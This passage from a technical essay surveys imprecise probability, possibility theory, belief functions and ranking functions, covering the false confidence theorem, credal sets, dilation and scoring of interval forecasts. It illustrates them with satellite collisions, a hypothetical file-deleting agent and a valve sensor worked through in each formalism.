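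Both interpretations give the numbers a meaning, but the second raises the question of conditioning again. One distribution within the bounds assigns probability 0.9 to temporary files, 0 to backups and 0.1 to legal records. Once the agent learns that somebody needs the folder, that distribution gives legal records a probability of 1, so neither 0.1 nor 0.25 is a valid upper bound. Martin's statistical method avoids this problem by recomputing the possibilities from all the data.

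### How bad data can make satellites look safe

The case for that method begins with satellite tracking. When operators calculate the probability that two objects will collide, worse data can make a collision look less likely. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) traces this effect to a general property of probability.

*Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) uses a simplified version in which the gap between the satellites at their closest approach is a point on a plane. Tracking measures each coordinate with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, and the agent starts with a flat prior. Suppose the satellites collide if they come within 10 meters of each other, and the measured gap is zero. The posterior probability of a collision is then 1 − exp(−10²/(2σ²)).

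| Tracking error σ (meters) | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.865 |
| 10 | 0.393 |
| 20 | 0.118 |
| 50 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.005 |

The most alarming measurement possible is a gap of zero. Even then, with an error of 100 meters, the agent is at least 99.5 percent confident that the satellites are safe, so it will be at least that confident whatever it measures, even if they are about to collide. Noise spreads the agent's probability over a wide area, and the collision zone is a tiny part of that area. Because the probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must sum to 1, any probability that noise takes from "collision" is added to "no collision".

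The false confidence theorem extends this to any method that turns data into a probability distribution with a bounded density over an unknown continuous quantity. Whatever the true value is, some false hypothesis gets a probability of at least 99 percent in at least 95 percent of data sets. The same holds if 99 and 95 are replaced by any other percentages below 100.

The proof takes a tiny interval around the true value and considers the hypothesis that the unknown lies outside it. This hypothesis is false, but the posterior gives it a high probability because so small an interval can't hold much. For example, suppose an agent with a flat prior sees one observation from a normal distribution with unit variance. It will always give at least 99.2 percent probability to the claim that the mean is more than 0.01 from its true value.

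Nobody is likely to act on a claim like that, so the theorem's importance depends on whether false confidence also affects claims that matter. *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (Carmichael and Williams, 2018) gives an example involving the ratio of two means. The true means were 0.1 and 0.01, so the ratio was 10, and the agent had 100 observations for each mean, with a standard deviation of 1. In more than 80 percent of data sets, the posterior assigned a probability of at most 5 percent to the true claim that the ratio was between 6 and 14.

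Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, proved that under a normal model, false confidence affects claims that an unknown quantity lies outside a convex region when its true value is on the region's edge. "The satellites will miss" is such a claim because the collision zone is a disc. He conjectures that false confidence affects all claims about non-linear quantities at least mildly, but how severely it affects each one is an open question.

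### Possibilistic inferential models

An inferential model, in Martin's terms, is a rule that turns data into degrees of support for hypotheses about an unknown. He calls it valid if, for every hypothesis H and every α between 0 and 1,

when H is true, the probability of getting data for which Π(H) ≤ α is at most α.

Equivalently, a false hypothesis gets a necessity of 1 − α or more at most a fraction α of the time.

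To build such a model, the agent first computes the relative likelihood of each candidate value θ, which is the probability (or density) of the data under θ divided by the highest value any candidate gives. It then computes the possibility of θ, which is how often data would give θ a relative likelihood this low or lower if θ were true. The possibility contour is the curve of these possibilities over all candidates. The possibility of a hypothesis is the contour's highest value among the candidates the hypothesis includes.

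Suppose the agent observes the value 2 from a normal distribution with unknown mean and unit variance. The relative likelihood of θ is exp(−(2 − θ)²/2), which falls as θ moves away from 2. The possibility of θ is therefore the chance that an observation lands at least as far from θ as 2 does:

π(θ) = 2 × (1 − Φ(|2 − θ|)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x.

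| Candidate mean | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.317 | 1 | 0.317 | 0.046 |

The most possible mean at or below 0 is 0 itself, so "the mean is at most 0" has a possibility of 0.046 and "the mean is positive" has a necessity of 0.954. The numbers in the table are two-sided p-values.

The model is valid because a true hypothesis contains the true mean, so its possibility is at least the contour's height at that mean. By construction, the chance that this height is α or less is at most α. The same argument covers all hypotheses at once, so the guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the hypothesis after seeing the data. The model also removes the false confidence in the proof's example. If the true mean is 1, the false claim that it isn't within 0.01 of 1 has a probability of 99.5 percent under a flat prior, but a necessity of only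 0.68.

In the satellite example, more tracking noise now raises the possibility of a collision, as it should. If the measured gap is 50 meters, the possibility is nearly zero with a tracking error of 5 meters, 0.14 with an error of 20 meters and 0.92 with an error of 100 meters. An agent that maneuvers whenever the possibility exceeds 0.05 will fail to maneuver in at most 5 percent of the encounters that are heading for a collision.

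Cunen and colleagues instead prefer a probability distribution for the distance, calibrated to give correct one-sided intervals. In their simulations of satellites barely on a collision course, it wrongly gave more than 95 percent confidence in a miss only 5 percent of the time. But the theorem still applies to it because it is a probability distribution. Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, simulated satellites whose true distance was 2 units. The calibrated distribution tended to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance was below 1.5 or above 2.5. Turning the same distribution into a possibility contour solved the problem.

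### The cost in precision

Validity alone is easy to achieve, since an agent that always gives every hypothesis a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0 can never be confident of anything false. A useful model has to give narrower bounds for some hypotheses, but it is still less precise than a posterior. After observing 2, a Bayesian with a flat prior gives a probability of 0.023 to a mean of at most 0, while the possibilistic agent only bounds that probability between 0 and 0.046. For a mean above 2, the Bayesian gives 0.5 and the possibilistic agent gives the full range from 0 to 1.

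For satellites, this protection leads to unnecessary maneuvers. If the tracking error is 100 meters, an operator following the 5 percent rule must maneuver whenever the measured gap is under about 255 meters, although only an actual gap of less than 10 meters is dangerous. Reducing the error to 5 meters lowers the threshold to about 22 meters.

Martin and Jonathan Williams proved that, under standard conditions, the loss of efficiency vanishes as data accumulate. With limited data, answers about one quantity in a model with several unknowns can be very wide. Martin has a method that gives narrower answers about a single quantity, but it becomes less efficient as the number of other unknowns grows.

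The guarantee also depends on the statistical model being correct. An agent that assumes its access log works would compute a contour that is valid if the log does work. If the log is broken, the agent could still be confidently wrong about who needs the folder. Martin has extended the method to cases without a parametric model, but the agent then typically uses the observed data to approximate the true distribution, and a broken log would corrupt that data.

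### Do Bayesians accept the criticism?

Martin himself says that statisticians largely haven't taken the theorem seriously, partly because it is obvious that some false hypotheses will get high probability. Commenters on the LessWrong post *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning* illustrate this with a bullet hole. If you draw a small enough circle around the hole, anybody would have been nearly certain before the shot that the bullet would land outside it. The commenters also defend the low collision probabilities. Satellites rarely collide, so somebody who knows almost nothing about a particular pair should expect them to miss, and a maneuver made without good data could cause a collision.

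The theorem concerns how often the data will mislead when the truth is fixed, while a Bayesian takes the data as fixed and asks how often each possible truth lies behind them. If the flat prior matched the real frequency of gaps, the Bayesian figures would be exactly right. About 0.5 percent of the encounters given a 0.5 percent chance of collision would end in one, though the agent would have been 99.5 percent confident of safety before each of those collisions.

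Martin accepts part of this reply. In *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023), he says that there is no false confidence if the prior probabilities are real and part of the model. He objects to default priors used in place of missing knowledge, which some Bayesians also distrust. Andrew Gelman, in *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015), writes that such priors give conclusions that are too strong, and that a more informative prior often gives weaker and more plausible ones. He would still use Bayesian probabilities, but with a better prior.

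Satellite analysts have mostly kept using collision probabilities as well. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, written for NASA's collision-risk program, Hejduk, Snow and Newman acknowledge that the usual calculation can give a false sense of safety when positions are very uncertain, but conclude that operators should still treat those probabilities like any others when deciding whether to maneuver. Hejduk and Snow (2024) add in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* that many proposed replacements are purely theoretical and don't address the practical questions.

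Their position makes sense for satellites, where maneuvering on poor data uses fuel and can create new danger. But the disk-cleaning agent can leave a folder alone with little harm. An agent with a safe default benefits more from a limit on how often it will be confident of a false claim of safety, and it is less affected by the lost precision.

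## Imprecise probability and sets of distributions

Belief functions and possibilities can both serve as bounds on probability, and many distributions usually fit within the bounds. Imprecise probability represents an agent's state of belief directly as a set of distributions, called a credal set, which contains every distribution that the agent's evidence doesn't rule out. Most theorists require the set to be closed and convex, so that it includes its boundary and every weighted average of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee of ordinary Bayesians, each with one distribution. The agent has a definite opinion only where the committee members agree.

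### Lower expectations as prices

The lower probability of an event is its smallest probability under any distribution in the set, and the upper probability is its largest. If the disk-cleaning agent's priors for "somebody needs the folder" range from 0.1 to 0.4, its lower and upper probabilities for "nobody needs it" are 0.6 and 0.9.

The set of distributions also gives lower and upper expectations for a gamble, which is any act with an uncertain payoff. These are the gamble's smallest and largest expected values over the set. In Peter Walley's theory, the lower expectation is the highest price the agent will pay for the gamble, and the upper expectation is the lowest price at which the agent will sell it.

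Deleting the folder is worth 10 if nobody needs it and −50 if somebody does, so its expected value is 10 − 60p, where p is the probability that somebody needs it. If p ranges from 0.1 to 0.4 across the agent's set of distributions, the lower expectation is −14 and the upper is 4. The agent would buy this gamble only at a price of −14 or less, meaning that somebody pays it at least 14 to accept, and would sell it only at 4 or more. At prices in between, it does neither. A Bayesian agent with p = 0.2 has a single price of −2 for both buying and selling.

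Lower and upper probabilities omit some of the information in a credal set. If an agent knows nothing about a coin's bias, heads and tails each have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. These bounds don't imply that the probabilities of heads and tails sum to 1 in every distribution in the set. Lower expectations do imply this, because a gamble that pays $1 either way has a lower expectation of exactly $1.

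Convexity is more controversial. Suppose one member of the set gives each of two folders a 1/3 chance of being needed, another gives each a 2/3 chance, and the folders are independent under both. Their equal-weight average gives each folder a 1/2 chance, but it gives a 5/18 chance that both are needed, rather than the 1/4 that independence requires. Convexity therefore adds members under which the folders are not independent, even though they are independent under both original members. Adding these averages doesn't change the set's lower expectations, because a gamble's expected value under an average is never below its lowest expected value under the members being averaged.

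Credal sets can also show how small risks add up, which ranks and possibilities can't. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 folders had a 0.1 percent chance of being needed, and the chance that somebody needed at least one was 63 percent if the folders were independent. If the agent doesn't know how the folders are related, that chance could be anywhere from 0.1 percent, if people need either all of them or none, to 100 percent, if they always need exactly one.

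### Walley's coherence condition

Walley's condition applies to an agent's prices directly, without assuming that a credal set lies behind them. Let L(f) be the highest price the agent will pay for gamble f. If the agent has a price for every gamble, its prices are coherent when

L(f) ≥ the lowest payoff of f

L(c × f) = c × L(f), for every positive number c

L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).

Prices that meet these three requirements are the lower expectations of some closed, convex credal set, and every credal set produces prices that meet them. A Bayesian agent is the special case in which the third line is always an equality.

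Coherence requires more than avoiding a Dutch book. Suppose a folder holds only one of three things: temporary files, backups or legal records. An agent will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the folder holds temporary files, and up to 30 cents for a similar ticket on backups, but only 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on either. These prices don't expose the agent to a sure loss. They are still incoherent, because the agent would pay 80 cents for the first two tickets, which together pay exactly what the third does. If it would also pay 30 cents for a ticket on legal records, it would face a sure loss, since it would spend $1.10 on three tickets that return $1.

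### Conditioning every member

When the agent learns E, it conditionalizes each distribution in its set and discards those that gave E a probability of zero:

new set = {P(· given E), for every P in the old set with P(E) > 0}.

In Walley's version of this rule, the agent's new price for a gamble is the most it would have agreed to pay for it beforehand, in a deal that is cancelled if E turns out to be false.

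This rule protects an agent from a wrong model only if some member of the set allows for the error. If every member assumes that the access log works, five weeks with no openings lower the agent's interval from 0.1–0.4 to 0.002–0.011, and the agent deletes the folder. Now suppose the set also includes members that give a broken log any probability up to 0.5. The upper probability after five weeks is then about 0.30, and the lower expectation of deletion is about −8. The designer still has to think of the possibility that the log is broken, without needing to settle on a probability for it.

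### Learning about a bag of marbles

In *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), Walley proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model as a way for an agent to start with almost no opinion and still learn. He used the example of a bag of marbles whose contents are completely unknown. The model is named after the Dirichlet distributions, a standard family of priors for unknown proportions.

A prior from this family makes an agent behave as if it had already seen s draws, a fraction t of them red. After N real draws, n of them red, the probability that the next marble is red is

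(n + s × t) / (N + s).

Walley's credal set fixes s and includes every t between 0 and 1. Letting t approach 0 and then 1 gives the bounds

lower = n / (N + s) and upper = (n + s) / (N + s).

With s = 2 and 7 red marbles in 10 draws, the interval runs from 7/12 to 9/12. The lower bound is the proportion of red marbles if there had been two more draws and neither was red, and the upper bound is the proportion if both were red. The same formula applies to folders, with "needed" in place of "red".

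| Evidence, with s = 2 | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0 | 1 |
| 1 success in 5 | 0.143 | 0.429 |
| 7 successes in 10 | 0.583 | 0.750 |
| 200 successes in 1,000 | 0.1996 | 0.2016 |

The model also avoids the problem in Shafer's example of life around Sirius, where the answer depended on how finely the agent divided the possibilities. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard 2006) uses Walley's example of six marbles drawn in the order blue, green, blue, blue, green, red. With s = 2, the model puts the probability that the next marble is red between 1/8 and 3/8, however many other colors the agent lists. Laplace's rule gives 1/4 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 2/9 if they are red, blue and green.

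The designer still has to choose s, which controls how fast the agent learns. The usual choice of 2 is disputed. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes that with s = 2 the model learns too fast when an outcome has never occurred. For example, after 100 folders that nobody needed, the upper probability that someone needs the next one would be only 0.02. Disasters are often outcomes that have never occurred, so a safety engineer might want a larger s.

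An agent with some prior information can also let s vary, so that a wide interval warns it when the data conflict with its expectations. Suppose it expects between 10 and 20 percent of folders to be needed, and lets s range from 2 to 20. If 1 of 10 folders is needed, its interval is 0.10 to 0.17. If 8 of 10 are needed, the interval is 0.33 to 0.70, which is much wider even though the amount of data is the same. A single prior from this family would just give an estimate between the expectation and the data.

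### Ignorance that no data can reduce

The natural credal set for an agent that knows nothing is the vacuous one, which contains every distribution. It handles van Fraassen's cube factory well because the probability that a cube's side is at most half a meter ranges from 0 to 1 whether the agent describes the cubes by side length, face area or volume.

But an agent with a vacuous set can't learn. Let x be a member's prior that somebody needs the folder. After a week with no openings, its new probability is

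0.4x / (0.4x + 0.9(1 − x)).

This is 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1, and it takes every value in between as x varies. The agent started with the interval from 0 to 1 and still has it, and another thousand weeks would not change it. This problem is called belief inertia.

Excluding the extremes is enough to restore learning. If the priors range from 0.01 to 0.99, the upper probability falls to about 0.03 after ten quiet weeks. If they go up to 0.999999, it is still above 0.99 after ten weeks but about 0.08 after twenty.

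The imprecise Dirichlet model also starts with an interval from 0 to 1 for the first marble, but it can still learn. The distributions in its set give different probabilities for the first marble, but they all give the observed frequency the same weight relative to the prior. A vacuous set also includes distributions that fix the proportion of red marbles in advance, at 30 percent for example, and no number of draws will change that proportion. So an agent can start out almost completely ignorant about the next draw, but to learn, it has to limit how much weight its distributions give to the prior relative to the data.

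Even the Dirichlet model needs reliable observations. Suppose each record of whether somebody needed a folder has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. A member with t close enough to 0 gives such a high probability to nobody needing these folders that it attributes every record to the contrary to error. A member with t close enough to 1 likewise attributes every record of an unneeded folder to error, so the interval stays at 0 to 1 whatever the data. If the records were perfect, a single needed folder would refute the members with t near 0. Real sensors and logs make mistakes, so a designer would also have to keep t away from 0 and 1.

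Walley wasn't troubled by belief inertia. He thought that anyone with a vacuous prior should expect vacuous conclusions, and that nearly vacuous priors could still lead to reasonable conclusions. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that a vacuous prior is never a legitimate state of belief. Another proposal changes the update rule so that the agent drops priors that gave the evidence a very low probability. If the disk-cleaning agent drops every prior that gave ten quiet weeks less than a tenth of the probability that the best prior gave them, its interval shrinks from [0, 1] to [0, 0.003]. This restores learning, but if the log were broken, it would also make the agent confident in a false conclusion.

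### Dilation

Conditioning every member of a credal set can also widen the interval of probabilities for an event. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and a second coin whose bias is completely unknown, and tells the agent only whether the two results match. Each member of the set has its own probability of heads for the second coin.

| Second coin's chance of heads | First coin heads: before | After "they match" | After "they differ" |
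|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Every distribution in the set starts with a probability of 1/2 that the first coin landed heads. Whichever answer the agent hears, its probability for heads spreads to the whole interval from 0 to 1. This is called dilation, where an agent's interval for an event widens whatever the evidence turns out to be. Dilation also occurs in the three prisoners puzzle, where prisoner a's chance of a pardon spreads from 1/3 to a range from 0 to 1/2 whichever man the jailer names.

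The reverse, in which every outcome puts the new interval strictly inside the old one, can't happen in an experiment with finitely many outcomes. For the distribution that gives the event its highest probability, that probability is an average of the updated probabilities after each outcome, so at least one of them must be as high or higher. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) proves results of this kind and cites dilation as a reason to look for other update rules. The interval can still become narrower after every outcome if it also moves. Suppose the prior probabilities of an event range from 0.1 to 0.9, and a test will either multiply or divide the odds by 100. The interval then becomes about 0.92 to 0.999 or about 0.001 to 0.08.

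Philosophers who consider dilation a defect point out that the match seems irrelevant to the first coin, since the agent knows nothing about the second. Roger White adds an argument from the reflection principle, which requires an agent's present belief to agree with the belief it expects to have later. The agent knows it will have the interval from 0 to 1 whether or not the coins match, so the principle requires it to have that interval now, even though it knows the first coin is fair.

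Defenders reply that the match is irrelevant only if the second coin is fair. If the second coin is known to land heads 90 percent of the time, even a strict Bayesian gives the first coin a 90 percent chance of heads after learning that they match. An agent that can't rule out any bias in the second coin can't rule out that the match is strong evidence for heads, or for tails. The two outcomes also lead to different belief states, although the intervals are the same. A distribution in the set that moves to 0.9 after "they match" moves to 0.1 after "they differ", so each distribution satisfies the reflection principle.

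*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) argues that choosing an update rule means making an assumption about how information came to be missing. It also describes the opposite problem, in which a rule puts the new interval strictly inside the old one whatever the agent learns, as if it created knowledge from nothing.

The defenders seem right about what the agent should believe, but dilation could still cause practical trouble. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent has audited its folders and gives each a 20 percent chance of being needed. It then gets an anonymous message about one folder from a source whose reliability could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent's probability interval for that folder widens to 0 to 1, whether the message is "needed" or "not needed". Anyone who can send such messages could keep a cautious agent from acting. The remedy is to assume a little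 more about the source. If it is right between 50 and 90 percent of the time, "needed" gives an interval from 0.20 to 0.69 and "not needed" gives one from 0.03 to 0.20.

Dilation also shows that an interval's width is a poor measure of how much evidence an agent has. The news gave the agent more evidence, but the first coin's probability went from precise to completely imprecise. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) notes that no single number sums up a credal set's uncertainty, and that different measures capture different aspects of it.

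### Scoring an interval

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The rule is strictly proper because an agent with a credence of 0.2, say, minimizes its expected penalty only by reporting 0.2. Designers can use such rules to reward honest probabilities. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no strictly proper rule gives imprecise forecasts a single numerical score.

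*The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield, 2017) gives a simple proof that, for any interval forecast for a coin, some precise forecast is exactly as accurate however the coin lands. Suppose the interval forecast scores r if the coin lands heads. The scores of precise forecasts on heads vary continuously from worst to best, so some precise forecast also scores r on heads. If one of these two forecasts scored better on tails, it would never do worse than the other and would sometimes do better, so nobody would have a reason to make the other forecast. Defenders of imprecision think that evidence can justify either, so the two must also score the same on tails.

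Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, examine which assumption to give up. Allowing jumps in the score doesn't help unless it jumps almost everywhere, and allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either. They prefer to drop the requirement that an agent consider its own belief state uniquely rational. But they prove that, under some plausible conditions, any remaining measure scores only one number in the interval, such as its midpoint. Total ignorance then gets the same score as a well-supported 1/2. They accept this because they think imprecision reflects the quality of the evidence, which is different from accuracy. For example, someone who believes that every nineteenth-century president had mutton chops is as accurate about Chester Arthur's facial hair as a historian who has studied him.

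Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, got around the theorem by involving the forecast's user. Suppose an agent's true interval is 0.1 to 0.4. The user will blend the two ends with random weights, act on the result, and pay the agent a share of the proceeds. If the agent knew the weights in advance, it could report only the blend. Because the user draws them after the report and any weights are possible, the agent does best by reporting both ends truthfully.

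This scheme assumes that the agent evaluates its own uncertain payment with the same weights as the user. An agent that judged its payment by the worst case might still have a reason to misreport. The user's decision must also be detailed enough to distinguish between blends, and a choice between deleting and keeping a folder is too coarse for that.

Konek (2023), in *Evaluating imprecise forecasts*, instead scores the set of gambles that an agent finds acceptable, with one penalty for accepting bad gambles and another for missing good ones. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a weaker test called imprecise calibration, in which the number of events that occur must lie between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. For example, an agent that gives each of 100 folders a probability of 0.1 to 0.4 of being needed passes if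 people need between 10 and 40 of them, but an agent that always forecasts 0 to 1 passes whatever happens.

A user of imprecise probabilities has to decide how much to value precision. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier* (2026) approaches this by showing people the outputs of a precise and a possibly imprecise image classifier side by side. It describes the closest work on scoring credal sets as mainly theoretical, without a fully operational protocol. For now, a designer can use a standard formula to reward an AI agent for reporting honest probabilities, but has no equally simple way to reward it for reporting honest probability intervals.

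### A distribution over distributions

A hierarchical model puts a probability on each member of the set, which is how the Bayesian agent could distinguish an audit from a guess. But if the agent averages over the members to make its decision, it uses a single probability again, so it can't have the preferences in Ellsberg's urn or leave two options unranked.

The difference can affect what an agent does. Suppose deleting a needed folder has a value of −30 instead of −50, so that deletion is worth 10 − 40p. One agent has an audit of 1,000 folders, 200 of them needed, and another has seen only 5 folders, 1 of them needed. With a hierarchical model that gives p a mean of 0.2 in both cases, each agent values deletion at 2 and deletes the folder. With the imprecise Dirichlet model and s = 2, the lower expectation of deletion is about 1.9 for the first agent and −7.1 for the second. If they act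 on lower expectations, one of several possible rules, the first agent deletes the folder and the second does not.

A Bayesian could imitate the imprecise agent here by raising its probability that somebody needs the folder to 0.43. But for an act that pays off only if somebody needs the folder, such as buying extra backup space, the imprecise agent would use 0.14, and no single probability produces caution in both cases. A Bayesian can reply that this caution is a matter of values and belongs in the utilities. The hierarchical model does represent the agent's evidence, so the disagreement is over whether the weakness of that evidence should change a decision that can't wait.

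### Where the edges come from

If an agent's evidence doesn't justify an exact probability such as 0.2, it is hard to see how that evidence could justify the exact endpoints of an interval such as 0.1 to 0.4. The agent could use a set of credal sets instead, but that would have exact boundaries too. The philosopher Jon Williamson concludes that the agent should use a single probability.

Some researchers have developed richer models. Lyon (2017), in *Vague Credence*, combines a precise probability with an interval and treats them as two aspects of one vague belief. Campbell-Moore and Konek (2019), in *Believing Probabilistic Contents*, study belief states made of sets of sets of probabilities. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) adds further levels, partly to stop dilation at the highest level, although that result depends on a conjecture.

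The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the practical answer that a model needs only as much detail as its purpose requires. An engineer can ignore the moon's gravity when calculating a cannonball's path, but not when predicting tides. This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, since every formal model of belief has some arbitrary precision.

For an agent that acts on lower expectations, though, the endpoints matter most. With the original utilities, the disk-cleaning agent deletes the folder if its upper probability is 0.16 but not if it is 0.17. A Bayesian agent has the same cutoff for its single probability, but its designer can tune that probability against data with a strictly proper score. The designer of an imprecise agent has to set the endpoints largely by judgment.

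## One case of changing evidence worked in each formalism

Suppose a robot in a chemical plant believes that a valve is closed, and a sensor then reports that it is open. The sensor reports "open" 80 percent of the time when the valve is open and 20 percent of the time when it is closed, so the report has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of "open". A Bayesian robot with a prior of 0.9 for "closed" starts with odds of 9 to 1. The report reduces those odds to 9 to 4, so the probability that the valve is closed falls to 0.69.

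A robot with a credal set might use every prior from 0.80 to 0.95. Conditioning each prior on the report gives posteriors from 0.50 to 0.83.

A robot that uses belief functions assigns a mass of 0.9 to "closed" and 0.1 to the whole set. It represents the report as a mass of 0.8 on "open" and 0.2 on the whole set. Dempster's rule discards the conflict of 0.72 and scales up the rest, giving 0.64 to "closed" and 0.29 to "open", with 0.07 uncommitted.

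A robot using possibility theory initially gives "closed" a possibility of 1 and "open" 0.1. It gives the report a possibility of 0.25 under "closed" and 1 under "open". Multiplying the values for each state gives 0.25 for "closed" and 0.1 for "open", and dividing both by 0.25 rescales them to 1 and 0.4. The purely ordinal version of the theory takes the minimum instead of multiplying, which also gives 0.25 and 0.1, but it then raises only the larger number to 1 and leaves "open" at 0.1.

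The last robot uses ranks. It believes "closed" with a firmness of 2, and each report of "open" shifts the balance by one rank, so after one report it still believes "closed", with a firmness of 1.

Now a second, independent sensor also reports that the valve is open.

| Robot | At first | After one report | After two reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Closed 0.90 | Closed 0.69 | Closed 0.36 |
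| Credal set | Closed 0.80–0.95 | Closed 0.50–0.83 | Closed 0.20–0.54 |
| Belief functions | Closed 0.90, uncommitted 0.10 | Closed 0.64, open 0.29, uncommitted 0.07 | Closed 0.26, open 0.71, uncommitted 0.03 |
| Possibility, product | Closed 1, open 0.1 | Closed 1, open 0.4 | Closed 0.625, open 1 |
| Possibility, minimum | Closed 1, open 0.1 | Closed 1, open 0.1 | Closed 1, open 0.1 |
| Ranks | Closed, firmness 2 | Closed, firmness 1 | No belief either way |

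Three of the robots now favor "open". The credal and ranking robots are undecided and need a third report. The robot that takes minimums will not change its conclusion, however many such reports arrive.

### How much depends on the inputs

Most of these differences come from the slightly different inputs given to the Bayesian, belief-function and product robots, not from the formalisms. If the belief-function robot had used masses of 8/9 and 3/4, and the product robot had started with a possibility of 1/9 for "open", all three would have favored "closed" by 9 to 4 after the first report, using plausibilities for the belief-function robot. The three ratios would stay equal after any further reports, so these robots would always change their conclusions at the same time.

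The credal robot is slower because of the prior in its set that takes the most evidence to overturn. A Bayesian with that prior, 0.95, would also need three reports. The credal formalism adds an intermediate state in which the robot's priors differ on which position is more probable.

The ranking robot is slower because its scale is coarse. If each rank stands for a factor of three, rounding the Bayesian probabilities gives the ranks in the table, and the 0.64 for "open" after two reports is too close to 0.5 to count as belief. *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) compares rounding probabilities to ranks before updating with rounding them afterwards. For the valve, the two methods agree for the first three reports. After the fourth, rounding before updating gives "closed" a rank of 2, and rounding afterwards gives it a rank of 3.

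The minimum rule is the only case where the failure to change comes from the formalism itself. Taking a minimum twice has the same effect as taking it once, so agreeing reports never reinforce each other. This is correct if the second sensor only repeats the first one's signal, but it discards evidence if the sensors are independent. A single report could still change this robot's conclusion if it gave "closed" a possibility below 0.1.

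### Adding a report or imposing it

All of these robots weighed the report against what they already believed. Spohn's own rule instead takes as input the firmness the belief should have afterwards. Under his rule, a robot that learns "open" with a firmness of 1 believes "open" immediately, and a second identical report changes nothing. Under Jin and Thielscher's rule, the robot also switches immediately, but the second report raises the firmness to 2.

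Belief functions allow the same choice. Dubois and Prade (2013) object in *Updating with belief functions, ordinal conditional functions and possibility measures* that Dempster's rule treats old and new information alike, which suits parallel sources better than updating. Their alternative gives the new report priority. For the valve, it would assign 0.80 to "open" and 0.18 to "closed" and leave 0.02 uncommitted, so this robot would also switch after one report. The choice between adding reports and imposing them can therefore matter more than the choice of formalism.

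Imposing a report can weaken a belief that the report confirms. If the ranking robot believes "closed" with a firmness of 2 and then learns "closed" with a firmness of 1, Spohn's rule lowers the firmness to 1. Dubois and Prade's possibilistic rule leaves the belief unchanged in such cases, on the grounds that the report adds no new information. If the robot instead adds reports by shifting ranks, the firmness rises to 3.

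In *Belief Revision with Uncertain Inputs in the Possibilistic Setting* (2013), Dubois and Prade separate two meanings of an uncertain report. It can be a constraint that the new beliefs must satisfy, or an observation that may be unreliable. Under their rule for either meaning, the robot believes "open" after one report. But if the report of "open" has certainty 0, treating it as a constraint makes the robot give up its opinion about the valve, while treating it as an unreliable observation has no effect. Treating reports as unreliable observations is safer when the sensor might be broken.

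### Order and conflict

Suppose instead that one sensor reports "open" and another, equally reliable, reports "closed". A robot that adds reports reaches the same beliefs whichever arrives first. (Under the minimum rule, order can matter for ties if the robot rescales after each report.) Under Spohn's rule with a firmness of 1 for each report, the robot believes the later report.

*A Precise Information Flow Measure from Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) points out that Dempster's rule lets an agent set aside a suspicious report and combine it later, once it has more hints about that report. The paper also warns that the reports aren't independent if an agent chooses each new input in response to the last output. A robot that tests the valve again because of an odd reading would be choosing its input this way.

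When a robot starts with no opinion, only belief functions leave it with final beliefs that show the sensors disagreed. For the Bayesian, the two reports cancel and the probability returns to 0.5. The credal interval also returns to where it started, the possibilities of "open" and "closed" both return to 1, and the ranking robot suspends judgment again. With belief functions, the robot starts with all its mass uncommitted and ends with 0.44 on "closed", 0.44 on "open" and only 0.11 uncommitted.

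That is an advantage of belief functions, but the trace is ambiguous, because similar masses could come from a maintenance record in which such valves were open about half the time. The discarded conflict, 0.64, is a clearer sign of disagreement. Smets's version of the rule records this number, but Dempster's doesn't. Robots using the other formalisms could keep a similar warning by storing the number they divide by. For the Bayesian robot with the 0.9 prior, for example, two reports of "open" had a probability of only 0.10.

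An agent that notices a conflict may want to take back one of the reports. *How to efficiently decombine belief functions?* (Pinto Prieto, de Haan and Destercke, 2024) studies how to do this with belief functions. The Bayesian and ranking robots can undo the update, as with the employee's retracted complaint. The minimum rule has no inverse, because if a report lowers a possibility from 0.5 to 0.25, the agent can't work out the old number from the new one.

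### Which formalisms contain which

The possibilistic robot and the belief-function robot started with the same beliefs. A mass of 0.9 on "closed" and 0.1 on the whole set gives "closed" a plausibility of 1 and "open" a plausibility of 0.1, which equal the possibilistic robot's initial possibilities. Any possibility measure on finitely many outcomes corresponds in this way to a belief function with nested focal sets.

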